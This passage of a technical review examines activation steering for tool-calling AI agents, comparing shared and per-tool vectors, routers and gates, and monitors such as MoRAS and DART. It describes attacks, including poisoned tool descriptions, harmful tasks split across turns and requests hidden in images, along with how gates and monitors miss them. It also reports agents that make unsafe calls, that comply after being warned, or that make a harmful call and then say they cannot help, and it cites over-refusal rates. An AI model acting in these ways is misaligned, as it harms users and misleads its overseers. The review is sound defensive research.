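They also split the action direction into the parts inside and outside the judgment subspace, then scaled both up to the usual length. In Mistral, the outside part had about the same effect as the whole direction (0.0240 against 0.0238), and the inside part had about half as much. The small shared region therefore has some influence on action. But overlap alone is a poor guide to that influence. At a later layer in Gemma, overlap rose to 7.1 percent, yet the action direction there had almost no effect.

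In Gemma, adding the action direction in the judgment interface moved the verdict toward ALLOW in all 60 test cases. It had little effect in Qwen, and in Mistral the layer determined whether the verdict moved toward or away from ALLOW. Developers who leave such steering on while a Gemma-based office agent checks its own payments therefore risk making the check more permissive.

### What level of tailoring this supports

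Chen and colleagues built a separate action direction for each target tool, and each direction worked on families that weren't used to build it. For the payment tool, examples about missing approvals could therefore also help control payments to an unauthorised recipient. This is evidence against tailoring controls to each task, since developers wouldn't need a new control for every rule or job that involves the same tool.

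The evidence for tailoring controls to each *tool* is much weaker. With six training families, there are 120 training scenarios, 40 for each target tool, which implies that the study used only three tools. It compares judging with acting, and shows that a control for tool calls should come from activations recorded while the model is choosing a tool call. None of the appendices tests one tool's direction on another tool. If a repository tool's direction worked just as well on a data tool, the same results would support a single general action direction.

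Gupta and colleagues give some further support for tailoring to the interface. They computed a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, once in plain chat and once with tools present. The two directions were similar in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, with cosines of 0.74 to 0.80, but the cosine was 0.39 in Command R 7B and 0.21 in Llama 3.1 70B. So for some models, a direction computed in chat is a poor substitute for one computed with tools. However, their interventions used the chat direction, so it is unclear how much better the tool direction would have worked.

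The action directions may also succeed on unseen families because they make the model avoid the target tool, whatever the rule. The reported tests use scenarios in which the target call is forbidden, so a direction with this effect would pass them all, but it would also block legitimate payments. Ruling this out would require steering on the matching scenarios in which policy allows the call.

The results also don't measure how many harmful acts were prevented. In the example above, the model preferred the forbidden call by a margin of 0.29. Qwen's average shift of 0.095 would reduce that to about 0.19, so the model would still prefer the forbidden call. Some real cases must have smaller margins, but the averages don't show how often the preference changes.

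### Does every tool have its own direction?

The missing comparison between tools exists for a simpler decision, whether to call a tool at all. Wang and colleagues' separate vectors for code, mathematics, search and translation already assume that some tailoring helps with it. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, looked at the differences between tools directly. (They are a different team from the one behind *Says Block, Still Acts*.)

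Their agents start every step with a heading such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser. The heading marks the point where the model commits to its next kind of step, so they read and steer the activation there and nowhere else. For each tool they took 20 example problems with solutions written by GPT-4o, and computed

v_tool = average of (mean activation at Reasoning headings − mean activation at that tool's headings)

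Adding this vector pushes the model away from the tool. The tests covered five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three domains, each with its own tool: code for mathematics, search for questions about current facts, and questions to the user for vague requests.

Steering worked well in mathematics, where it cut Llama 3.1 8B's code calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem while accuracy slipped from 51.0 to 48.3 percent. On questions about current facts, Mistral Small's searches fell only from 1.73 to 1.48 per question, yet its accuracy dropped from 62 to 49 percent. Chen, Siu and colleagues attribute the loss to the searches having been necessary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the opposite intervention, removing the component along the vector, raised searches to 3.20 per question and still cut accuracy to 51 percent. Some of the loss seems to come from interfering with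 the activation at all.

Their geometric analysis found little order. Activations at Reasoning headings were nearly perpendicular to the vectors. Those at tool headings mostly pointed away from the suppressing vector, as expected, but they were widely scattered in two groups, and some pointed the same way as the vector. On Llama 3.1 70B, a trained probe separated Code headings from Reasoning headings perfectly (AUC 1.000), but steering along the probe's direction left 1.24 code calls per problem, compared with 0.24 for the difference in means. *Says Block, Still Acts* also found that the best direction for reading activations was not the best for steering.

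The vectors for the three domains had cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64, with code and search the most alike in every model. Chen, Siu and colleagues also listed the 10 percent of dimensions with the largest values in each vector. For pairs of tools, 11 to 23 percent of the dimensions on either list were on both. For all three tools, 4 to 7 percent of the dimensions on any list were on every list. They conclude from this that different tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

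The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Randomly chosen tenths would overlap by about 5 percent for a pair and 0.4 percent for all three, so the real overlaps are two to four times what chance would produce for pairs and more than ten times for all three. But part of the similarity comes from the formula, since every vector starts from an average over Reasoning headings. Each tool also came with its own subject matter, so differences between the code and search vectors might come from the differences between mathematics and current affairs.

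A test of the code vector on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the format in which an agent writes its calls may matter as much as the tool it is calling. The vector computed from steps written under headings removed 64 percent of the calls when the agent wrote its steps as JSON, a structured data format, but a vector computed from JSON steps removed only 16 percent when the agent used headings.

### One direction for many tools

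A month later, the same team tested directly what the geometry alone couldn't show. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), they gave Qwen3 4B a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, and ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to start a tool call. They built one shared direction from the difference in means between the questions most and least likely to prompt a call. They then used it to suppress calls to six tools that hadn't been used to build it, and compared it with a direction built for each tool, scaled to the same length. They measured suppression as the drop in the log-probability of starting a call.

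| Tool | Shared direction | Tool's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 25.3 | 18.4 |
| Weather | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| Unit conversion | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| Email | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| SQL database | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Stock price | 23.9 | 16.6 |

The shared direction did better on five of the six, which is the most direct evidence against the view that each tool needs its own control. The comparison wasn't quite even, since each tool's own direction came from only 200 matching requests, filled in from templates, plus some unrelated ones. But the ranking hardly matters, because even the smallest drop, 16.6, divides the probability of a call by about 16 million. Developers can stop calls to an unfamiliar tool using only the tools they already know.

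Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They wrote 500 pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. Qwen3 8B calls a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function and answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. Their tool-call vector is the mean difference between the two sets of activations at layer 24, taken at the last token of the prompt. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts produced a call every time, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts stopped every call.

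The same direction then switched calls on and off for web search, SQL and email, again in every test case, though Gong and colleagues set its length separately for each domain using examples from that domain. They also applied it without any adjustment in the middle of telecom conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. These conversations had 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history. The direction stopped 36.7 percent of the calls the model would have made and started a call in 70.0 percent of the turns the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5 percent of calls and started none. Across six other models, each with its own vector, the rate of stopping calls ranged from 61 to 97 percent and the rate of starting them from 7.5 to 92 percent.

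The title describes this vector as "shaped by suppression". This matters for designing a control for restraint, because the standing part of an agent's prompt already inclines the model to call a tool. Qwen3 8B's average probability of starting a call was 0.85 when the request used a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 when it used an analysis verb. When Gong and colleagues stripped the prompt down to the instructions on how to format a call, the probability was above 0.99 for both kinds of request.

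They decomposed the relevant layers into many small features and found that verbs like "discuss" activate features that suppress tool calls, while verbs like "write" mostly don't affect the tendency to call. Switching off five of the suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis requests from 3.0 to 25.5 percent. This suggests that calling a tool is close to the default in these prompts, and that not calling one requires an active suppressing signal. The request "Sort out the overdue invoices" contains no word that would trigger that signal.

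Whether a request signals that the model should hold back depends on the tool. With the file-writing tool available, requests to "review" code led to a call 4 percent of the time. When Gong and colleagues supplied a tool for submitting reviews instead, the same requests led to a call every time. Many tools can therefore share the direction that starts or stops a call, but the gate that decides when to use it must take into account which tool is available. Much of the tailoring is then needed in the gate rather than the direction.

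### Choosing the right call

Stopping tool calls is a crude way to make an agent safe, because the agent's job is to make them. When Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal to its level in chat, 80 to 96 percent of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The office agent needs to choose a different tool instead of paying, either to open the purchase order or to ask the user.

Separate vectors are clearly useful for changing which tool a model calls. The shared direction of Chen, Siu and colleagues mostly leaves that choice unchanged. At a strength that raised Qwen3 4B's call rate from 7 to 82 percent, calls still went largely to the appropriate tool. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then use the difference between two tools' averages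 to steer the model from one tool to the other. On a list of 15 invented tools, steering made eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters name the target tool in 56 to 78 percent of the pairs tested. Because each tool needs so few examples, the office agent's developers could have a vector for the payment tool within minutes of connecting it.

The vectors require few resources partly because they do little. In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues steer at the last layer, where the change can affect only the first token the model writes. Four of the 15 tools had names beginning with "get", and steering never switched a call from one of these to another. With 150 tools, three models named the exact target in only 20 to 25 percent of pairs. Tool names in real programming interfaces often share prefixes. On ToolBench, a collection of these interfaces, steering usually reached the right family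 of tools but reached the exact tool only about a third of the time. A developer with tools called "invoice_pay" and "invoice_hold" would have the same problem.

In the three models studied closely, the middle-layer vectors carried more than the tool's name. They changed the tool choice in more calls than a direction built only to raise the name's score. But none of these experiments tested whether the new choice was safer, and attempts to steer the value of an argument, such as a recipient or an amount, failed.

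Much of the danger in a tool call lies in its arguments. Several of Gupta and colleagues' rules for unsafe calls check the arguments, such as whether the recipient is approved, rather than which tool the model called. A fraudulent payment and a genuine one can use the same payment tool and differ only in the account number. A steering direction attached to that tool can make both payments less likely, but a separate check is needed to tell them apart.

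## The case for a shared direction adjusted to each input

Many tools seem to share the direction that starts or stops a call, but when to apply it depends on the tool. The office agent's developers could therefore compromise by keeping one common direction and adding a small vector for each family of tools. At run time, a router would select the vector that fits the input, and a gate would determine whether to steer at all. When the finance department connects the invoicing service, the developers would add only a vector for payments.

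In its strongest form, the proposal avoids the main weakness of each alternative. The shared direction provides some steering for an unfamiliar tool before any examples exist, and the tool's own vector improves the fit once they do. If the proposal is right, combining the two should work better than using either alone, which experiments can test.

### How ASA mixes its vectors

Wang and colleagues designed ASA for agents that call tools too rarely, the opposite of the office agent's problem. From the activation h at the last token of the prompt, its router picks one of four domains (code, mathematics, search or translation), and that domain's own probe estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool. The software then forms the mixture

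m = v̂_d + βv̂_global

where v̂_d is the chosen domain's vector, v̂_global is the global one, β is the global vector's weight, and the hats mean that both vectors have length one. The software then steers once:

h′ = h + gαm

The gate g is +1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 in between.

Suppose v̂_global is (1, 0), a payment vector is (0.6, 0.8), and β is 0.5. The mixture is (1.1, 0.8), with a length of about 1.36. If the payment vector were identical to the global one, the mixture would be (1.5, 0), with a length of 1.5. The same α therefore steers more strongly in domains that resemble the average, and an unusual domain may need a different α as well as a different vector.

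### What the domain vectors add

Wang and colleagues compared the four domain vectors by cosine similarity:

| Pair of domains | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Code and translation | 0.42 |
| Code and search | 0.37 |
| Mathematics and search | 0.29 |
| Code and mathematics | 0.17 |
| Mathematics and translation | 0.11 |
| Search and translation | 0.03 |

They conclude that the overlap is too small for one direction to serve every domain, and that a global vector would probably lead the model to use wrong tool names. But noise also lowers the similarity between vectors, and these were computed from only 320 examples in all. Low similarity also doesn't show how much the differences affect behaviour. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of ASA at a time on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

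The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 96 requests that need a tool and 96 that don't, so the table gives counts. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of calls that were needed) and R is recall (the share of needed calls that the model made). The last column covers all calls, needed or not.

| Version | Needed calls made, of 96 | False calls, of 96 | F1 | Calls with a valid tool name |
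|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 0.18 | 96% |
| Full ASA | 34 | 5 | 0.50 | 74% |
| Perfect router | 34 | 1 | 0.52 | 80% |
| Global vector only | 38 | 8 | 0.54 | 70% |
| Domain vector only | 12 | 21 | 0.19 | 76% |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 11 | 0.55 | 63% |
| No gate | 35 | 48 | 0.39 | 72% |
| Random direction | 10 | 8 | 0.18 | 94% |

The global vector is almost entirely responsible for getting the model to call tools. On its own, it scores slightly higher than the full method, while the domain vector alone scores about the same as no steering. The version that used the wrong domain vector had the highest F1 in the table. Tailoring the steering reduced false calls and somewhat improved tool names, but it did not raise F1.

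Even those gains are small. Full ASA made three fewer false calls than the global vector, which could easily be chance. Its tool names were valid more often, but it also made fewer calls. The global vector produced 31 needed calls that passed every check on format, tool name and arguments, while full ASA produced 27. The best argument for tailoring is the perfect router, which used the true domain labels and made only one false call. If a payment tool is involved, making one false call instead of eight is worth four missed calls. F1 doesn't account for the money that some mistakes cost.

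Removing the gate did far more damage than removing the domain vectors. Without the gate, the model called a tool on half of the requests that didn't need one, compared with 15 percent when unsteered. The gate's ability to subtract the mixture probably also explains how ASA reduced false calls below the unsteered level. This reduction is the part of the result closest to what the office agent needs.

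On Llama 8B, ASA raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.80 overall and from 0.40 to 0.98 in mathematics, though translation hardly changed because it was already at 0.96. These figures use the best steering strength for each domain, so the strength was tailored as well as the vector. On the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, steering produced no tool calls. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering can amplify an existing ability but can't create one.

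These experiments all tested whether a harmless request needed a tool, not safety, and they covered four domains and models of at most 8 billion parameters. A request to pay an invoice does need the payment tool, so the office agent's gate would instead have to detect that nobody has approved the payment.

### Adjusting the strength to the risk

Developers can also keep the vector's purpose fixed and vary how far it moves each activation. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) do this for models that accept images. Their method, MoRAS, defends against attacks in which the text looks innocent and the danger is in the picture, such as a photograph of a bomb with a question about how to make the item shown.

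MoRAS first has the model write a short caption for the image. It adds the caption and a safety instruction to the query and lets the model produce three tokens. It then measures how closely the model's predictions for those tokens resemble the start of a typical refusal. This similarity, S, sets the steering strength:

r = σ(a(S − S_b))

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The baseline S_b is the average similarity over 100 calibration queries, and a controls how sharply the strength rises as S passes S_b. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, the main model in the study, S_b is 0.712 and a is about 16. A query with S = 0.5 gets a strength of 0.03, and one with S = 0.9 gets 0.95.

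The software then returns to the original query and steers the first three tokens of the answer:

h′ = h + r(μ − h)

The point μ is the average activation at the same token position when the model responds to 50 harmful text requests. Unlike an ordinary refusal vector, which is the same for every query, μ − h starts from the current query's activation, h.

Park and colleagues compared the two on LLaVA 1.5 7B, using five kinds of attack. They report average attack success of 13.1 percent with the query-specific vector and 36.6 percent with the global one when they steered at layer 14, in the middle of the model. The results they list for the individual attacks average about 10 and 29 percent instead, but either pair makes the global vector roughly three times worse. Most of the gap comes from attacks that put text into the image. On FigStep, which hides a harmful request in a picture of a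 list, attack success was 13.4 percent with the query-specific vector and 57.8 percent with the global one. On JOOD, which blends harmful and harmless images, the two were almost level at 6.9 and 8.2 percent. (The figures for single attacks use the same set of harmful requests to compute μ.)

Calling this vector "query-specific" overstates how much it depends on the query, though. Suppose μ is (−2, 6). A query at (4, 2) gets the vector (−6, 4), and one at (8, 1) gets (−10, 5). At full strength, both land on (−2, 6), as any other query would, so this is a shared control with an adjustable length. The comparison also mixes direction with distance, because the global vector can stop short of the refusal region when a query starts far away, while μ − h always reaches it at full strength. A longer global vector might close some of the gap.

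Adjusting the strength has clearer benefits. Park and colleagues also ran MoRAS with the same strength for every query:

| Steering strength | Attack success, average of five attacks | MM-Vet score (image questions) | Sci-QA score (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.3% | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| 0.25 for every query | 39.3% | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| 0.5 for every query | 9.7% | 23.9 | 65.5 |
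| 0.75 for every query | 2.8% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Set by the risk score | 6.7% | 30.5 | 69.5 |

No fixed strength comes close to the combination in the last row. The drawback for an agent is that MoRAS steers every risky input toward the opening of a refusal. It can stop the office agent from discussing a fraudulent payment, but μ contains no information about opening the purchase order or asking the user to confirm the amount.

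### A library sorted by kind of harm

ASA sorts its vectors by subject, while *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by safety principle. It defines twenty principles, including privacy, cybersecurity, legal compliance and financial fraud, and computes one direction for each, from the average activation of unsafe cases to the average of safe ones. A direction is applied only when the current activation is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one. Several can be applied at once, and a harmless input should trigger few or none. This removes the need for a trained router that picks exactly one label.

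Li and colleagues tested this on three reasoning models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before answering. Two other language models scored both the reasoning and the answer. On 2,000 held-out prompts, steering reduced unsafe outputs by 10.8, 41.9 and 30.5 percent. On 2,000 prompts from four collections not used to build the directions, the reductions were 18.3, 39.8 and 48.0 percent. The model with the best balance of safety and accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, kept 97.7 percent of its accuracy on general benchmarks.

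The directions evidently carried over to prompts from new sources. But the new collections contain more of the same kinds of requests, such as direct harmful questions and jailbreaks, and the twenty principles stayed the same. The reductions are also measured against an unsteered model, so they don't show whether twenty directions work better than one. Sorting by harm could help the office agent, since a financial fraud direction might apply to both the email tool and the payment tool. It would still miss a genuine invoice that lacks a second signature, because the invoice breaks a company rule but none of the twenty principles.

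### Generating a vector from a description

A library still needs examples for each entry. Hypernetworks, networks whose output configures another network, could remove this need. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one to produce a steering vector from a written description of the desired behaviour and the steered model's internal activations. After training on thousands of descriptions, it outperformed earlier steering methods even on descriptions outside its training data, and did about as well as putting the instruction in the prompt. If this worked for tool safety, developers would only need to write a one-sentence description of the desired behaviour for the payment tool.

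*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the single vector with a series of small steps. Its method, FLAS, learns a function u that takes the current activation and the description c, and gives the direction of the next step:

h ← h + (T/N) · u(h, c, t)

The software repeats this N times. The total duration T acts as the steering strength, and t is the time elapsed. Since u is re-evaluated on the current activation before every step, the path can curve. With a single step and a fixed T, the formula reduces to many of the older methods. FLAS also worked on held-out descriptions, and its performance was stable for T between 0.5 and 4, with no tuning for each concept. It was still improving when the training set reached 16,000 concepts.

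A hypernetwork can take inputs other than descriptions. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from a few survey answers and trains a small hypernetwork to turn them into a steering vector for Llama 3 8B. The hypernetwork learns from the user's own answers to multiple-choice questions, so nobody has to define concepts or collect contrastive pairs. By analogy, an office agent might learn a vector from the payments a manager has approved and rejected. For free text, however, *VISTA*'s hypernetwork generates 16 artificial tokens for the front of the prompt instead of a vector.

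An independent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested HyperSteer and FLAS among 23 methods for working a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, using two Gemma 2 models. The researchers chose each method's steering strength on English prompts, then measured how much of the improvement remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Their score combines how clearly the concept appears, whether the answer still addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is.

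On Gemma 2 2B, HyperSteer kept 57 percent of its improvement and FLAS kept 43 percent, while an instruction in the prompt kept all of its improvement. HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly as before, but its answers became less fluent and strayed much further from the instruction they were answering. FLAS expressed the concept less strongly, with its gain falling from 1.06 to 0.47 points on a two-point scale.

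A-PSR held up best of the steering methods in this test, keeping 92 percent. It learns one direction for each concept and uses the activation only to set the strength at each token. Together with Park and colleagues' results, this suggests that adjusting the strength of a fixed direction is safer than computing a new direction for every input. The evidence is weak because A-PSR also steers at every layer, while HyperSteer and FLAS steer at one, and because a change of language is a much milder test than a change of tool.

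### Poisoned tool descriptions

*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* (ICML 2026) compares fixed and generated vectors as defenses against tool poisoning, an attack on agents. The attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before acting. For example, the invoicing service's description might tell the agent to forward every bank statement to an outside address. The study uses one model, Qwen3 8B with reasoning enabled, and MCPTox, a benchmark of these attacks.

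It tests three kinds of steering: the ordinary difference in means, a version of that vector filtered through a sparse autoencoder to keep selected features, and steering that a hypernetwork generates from the input. The two fixed vectors could change resistance to attack substantially. The difference in means often made the attack's hidden instruction less prominent in the model's reasoning, while the filtered vector often broke loops in which the model kept reinforcing its current line of thought. Neither effect is an increase in refusals, so counting refusals would misdescribe both.

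The hypernetwork could produce stronger defences than the fixed vectors, but it was very sensitive to the target outputs used in training and easily steered too far. Developers can check a fixed vector for damage once, across a range of strengths, whereas the hypernetwork generates a new, unchecked vector for each input. An agent that ignores the poisoned text and one that steering has left too confused to follow any instruction both count as successful defences. The study therefore calls for tests of ordinary ability and a look at the agent's reasoning alongside every defence rate. It describes its own results as preliminary.

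Tool poisoning also complicates generating a vector from the tool's own description, because whoever writes a malicious description would be supplying the input to the defence. Developers would have to write the sentence used to generate the vector themselves.

### When no domain fits

The main objection to this approach is that a router can only choose among the domains it was trained on. ASA's router must classify every input as code, mathematics, search or translation, so it will put a request to pay an invoice in one of these domains, possibly with high confidence.

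For the vector, the objection is weaker than it sounds. The mismatched version of ASA directly tests bad routing, and it had the best F1 of all, though it made 11 false calls instead of 5 and produced more invalid tool names. A wrong domain vector does limited harm when the global vector accompanies it, and developers who distrust the router can drop the domain vector and lose little. Another option is to replace fixed labels with clusters. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the example activations into clusters and gives each input the direction of the cluster it most resembles, without any training. That avoids forcing a payment into "translation", but the closest cluster can still be far from the input.

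The gate is more vulnerable to routing errors because ASA has a separate probe for each domain, so a request sent to the wrong domain may also get the wrong probe. If the mismatch test swapped only the vectors, as its description suggests, it didn't cover this. Adding a payments domain to ASA would therefore take a new vector, an updated router and, most importantly, a new probe.

AutoSteer, an earlier method that Park and colleagues used for comparison, shows how a trained gate can fail on unfamiliar attacks. It steers when a classifier trained on thousands of examples judges the input unsafe. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, it cut attack success from 47.2 to 8.3 percent on SPA-VL, a collection of harmful questions about images, but only from 59.3 to 55.0 percent on FigStep. It also made the model refuse 62.4 percent of the questions in XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, up from 4.0 percent without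 steering. The same design caught most FigStep attacks on another model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, so the failure isn't inevitable, but it is hard to predict, which is almost as much of a problem for someone connecting a new tool.

MoRAS cut FigStep's attack success rate to 2.8 percent on LLaVA 1.5 7B, with 7.2 percent refusals on XSTest. Its gate measures how close the model comes to refusing, rather than comparing the input with known attacks. Replacing the calibration queries with 100 from a different collection barely changed the results. A gate like this could in principle handle domains that nobody listed in advance.

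When a model has tools, though, its inclination to refuse may be a poor signal, because the models Rodríguez and colleagues studied refused much less often once they had tools. A gate that opens only on signs of refusal would stay shut in many of those cases. Developers could get around this by also giving the model the request as plain conversation, without tools, and using its inclination to refuse there to decide whether to steer the tool call.

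MoRAS already works much like this because it bases its steering on a rewritten query, and the rewriting provides most of the protection. When Park and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.5 7B only the caption and the safety instruction, without steering, attack success fell to 7.1 percent on SPA-VL and 2.8 percent on FigStep, compared with 7.6 and 2.8 percent for the full method. Steering restored normal performance on harmless questions, where the extra text had lowered the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 28.6.

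## The case for steering with text and rules instead of activations

Most of MoRAS's protection came from a caption and a safety instruction, which suggests a simpler way to run the office agent. When the finance department connects the invoicing service, the developers could add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to check that a manager has approved an invoice before paying it, and to ask the user if it can't tell. They wouldn't have to collect contrastive pairs or choose a layer and steering strength. The sentence can specify the exact tool, person and amount, and developers can read it, correct it and keep it when they switch to another model. There is also some evidence that prompt text affects an agent's actions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, writing BLOCK into the prompt shifted tool choice more than their action directions did.

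A model can ignore a text instruction, so proponents of this view also add rules outside the model. Ordinary software checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any that break a rule. The software doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it also works with models that developers can reach only through a hosted service. If text shapes what the agent attempts and rules limit what it can do, activation steering may have nothing to add.

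### Prompts against vectors

RealControlBench, the benchmark by Cai and colleagues, gives the broadest comparison of prompting and steering. Its eight baselines are the unmodified model, a prompt describing the wanted behaviour, and six internal methods. The internal methods are the difference in means, two variants of principal component analysis (PCA and LAT), the weights of a trained probe, a sparse autoencoder feature, and ITI, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. Cai and colleagues tested the baselines on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but tried the sparse autoencoder only on Gemma.

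The part closest to the office agent's problem tests whether the agent correctly chooses between calling a tool, asking for a missing detail and declining. In the single-turn track, the agent makes this choice once, and a scripted follow-up then supplies whatever was missing so it can make the call. The multi-turn track uses 600 longer conversations, in which every call runs in a simulated environment and later steps depend on earlier ones. To pass, the agent must complete the task and correctly handle the turn where a detail or tool is missing.

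A separate part tests instruction following with five constraints on the form of an answer, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. The table compares the prompt with whichever internal method did best in each row.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Prompt | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Qwen3 8B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
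| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |
| First decision | Qwen3 8B | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 38.7% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Follow-up | Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 20.5% | 45.3% | 26.5% |
| Multi-turn | Qwen3 8B | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

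Prompting did far better than the internal methods at instruction following. One constraint was to end with the exact words "Hope this helps!", and no internal method ever did so on any model. A direction seems to convey exact content poorly. That matters for an office agent because a company's rules are full of exact details, such as who approves payments and above what amount approval is required.

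Prompting also had the highest follow-up success on all three models. On Qwen, PCA slightly beat the prompt on the first decision but fell well behind on the follow-up. One plausible reason is that an instruction to ask for missing details stops applying once the user supplies them, while a fixed vector keeps steering the model toward asking for as long as it is applied.

Internal steering did best in the multi-turn track, but its lead over prompting was small. On Qwen, steering scored 10.5 percent and the prompt 9.5 percent, or 63 conversations against 57. On Gemma, the difference was 7 conversations against 6. The comparison is also biased towards steering, because it sets the best of five or six internal methods against a single prompt. Llama provides the most persuasive evidence for steering, since four of its five internal methods beat the prompt.

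Success rates were so low that the models mostly failed at the underlying task, regardless of the control method. The scores are weak evidence about current frontier agents, which are far more capable and probably follow prompts much better. Still, Cartagena and Teixeira found that these agents don't always follow prompts.

In the benchmark's safety test, a model labels an agent's next action as safe or unsafe. The best internal method scored slightly higher than the prompt on Qwen (48.3 against 46.9 percent) and Gemma (51.1 against 48.9 percent), but lower on Llama (46.1 against 51.1 percent). The test measures judgment, and Chen and colleagues found that changing a model's judgment has little effect on its actions. None of the eight baselines combines a prompt with steering, so the benchmark can't show whether the two work better together.

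### Detecting with activations, correcting with text

The developers of the office agent have to anticipate a danger to write a standing instruction against it. They might instead monitor the agent's activations and add an instruction only when something seems wrong. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind ASA) describes such a system, called DART. It is meant for attacks spread over several turns, where each step looks permissible by itself.

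DART divides the agent's context into segments. A segment is a new user message, tool result or document, plus whatever the agent has written since the previous one. After each segment, the software reads the activation of the last token at one layer and computes the change:

δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ

The starting direction w is the average change in harmful runs minus the average change in benign runs. After cleaning w up into a direction u, the software scores each segment by the dot product of δᵢ with u and adds up the scores:

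A_t = Σ δᵢ · u = (h_{t+1} − h₀) · u

The intermediate readings cancel, so the total is how far the activation has moved along u since the system prompt. Because h₀ is constant for a given system prompt, the total is equivalent to an ordinary linear probe on the current activation. DART differs from other linear probes in how it finds u.

The clean-up is necessary because harmless segments also move the activation. Suppose an ordinary segment changes it by (1, −2) on average and a harmful one by (2, 0). Then w = (1, 2), which gives ordinary segments a score of −3 and harmful ones a score of 2. After three ordinary segments the total is −9. A harmful fourth segment raises it only to −7, so the total is highest near the start of the run and the attack goes unnoticed. Removing the part of w that lies along (1, −2) leaves (1.6, 0.8). Ordinary segments now score 0, so the total stays at 0 until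 the harmful segment raises it to 3.2.

Ordinary segments still vary around their average, so Wang and colleagues also remove the directions in which benign changes vary most. In the two Qwen models they examined, these directions mainly reflected how far into the run a segment came, whether it came from a user or a tool, and which tool. This ordinary variation can obscure the signal of a brief attack if it isn't removed.

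If the total passes a threshold, DART finds the highest-scoring segment and adds a reminder that quotes it. The reminder tells the agent not to carry out that step or the wider task, and to say that it can't help. The agent then chooses its next action again. The threshold comes from benign runs, with a target of at most 10 percent false alarms.

### How well the reminders worked

Wang and colleagues tested DART on six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using two benchmarks. In MT-AgentRisk, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests to an agent with access to files, a terminal, a database and a browser. ASEval consists of otherwise normal runs with harmful instructions inserted. These runs average 6.7 segments, 1.8 of them harmful. The table gives averages over the six models, except for the catch rates on ASEval.

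| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 100% | 60–85%, depending on the model |
| False alarms on benign runs | 12% | 0% |
| Attack success without DART | 84% | 97% |
| Attack success with DART | 25% | 52% |
| Benign runs not refused, without DART | 93% | 97% |
| Benign runs not refused, with DART | 85% | 97% |

The clean-up helped most on ASEval, where the raw direction detected only 7 to 40 percent of attacks. On MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the attack, the raw direction detected every attack without the clean-up.

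The drop in attack success is harder to interpret, because an attack counts as successful whenever the agent's final response isn't a refusal, and the reminder tells the agent to refuse. If an agent made a harmful tool call and then said it couldn't help, as some did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, the attack would count as a failure. The attack figures may therefore overstate how well DART protects against attacks.

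Even by this measure, the main problem on MT-AgentRisk came after detection. DART flagged every attack, but Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B complied with about half of them after reading a reminder not to, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B refused them all. The reminder also disrupted benign runs. Mistral had the highest false alarm rate, 28 percent, and its share of benign runs without a refusal fell from 97.5 to 75 percent, so most false alarms seem to have ended a legitimate task.

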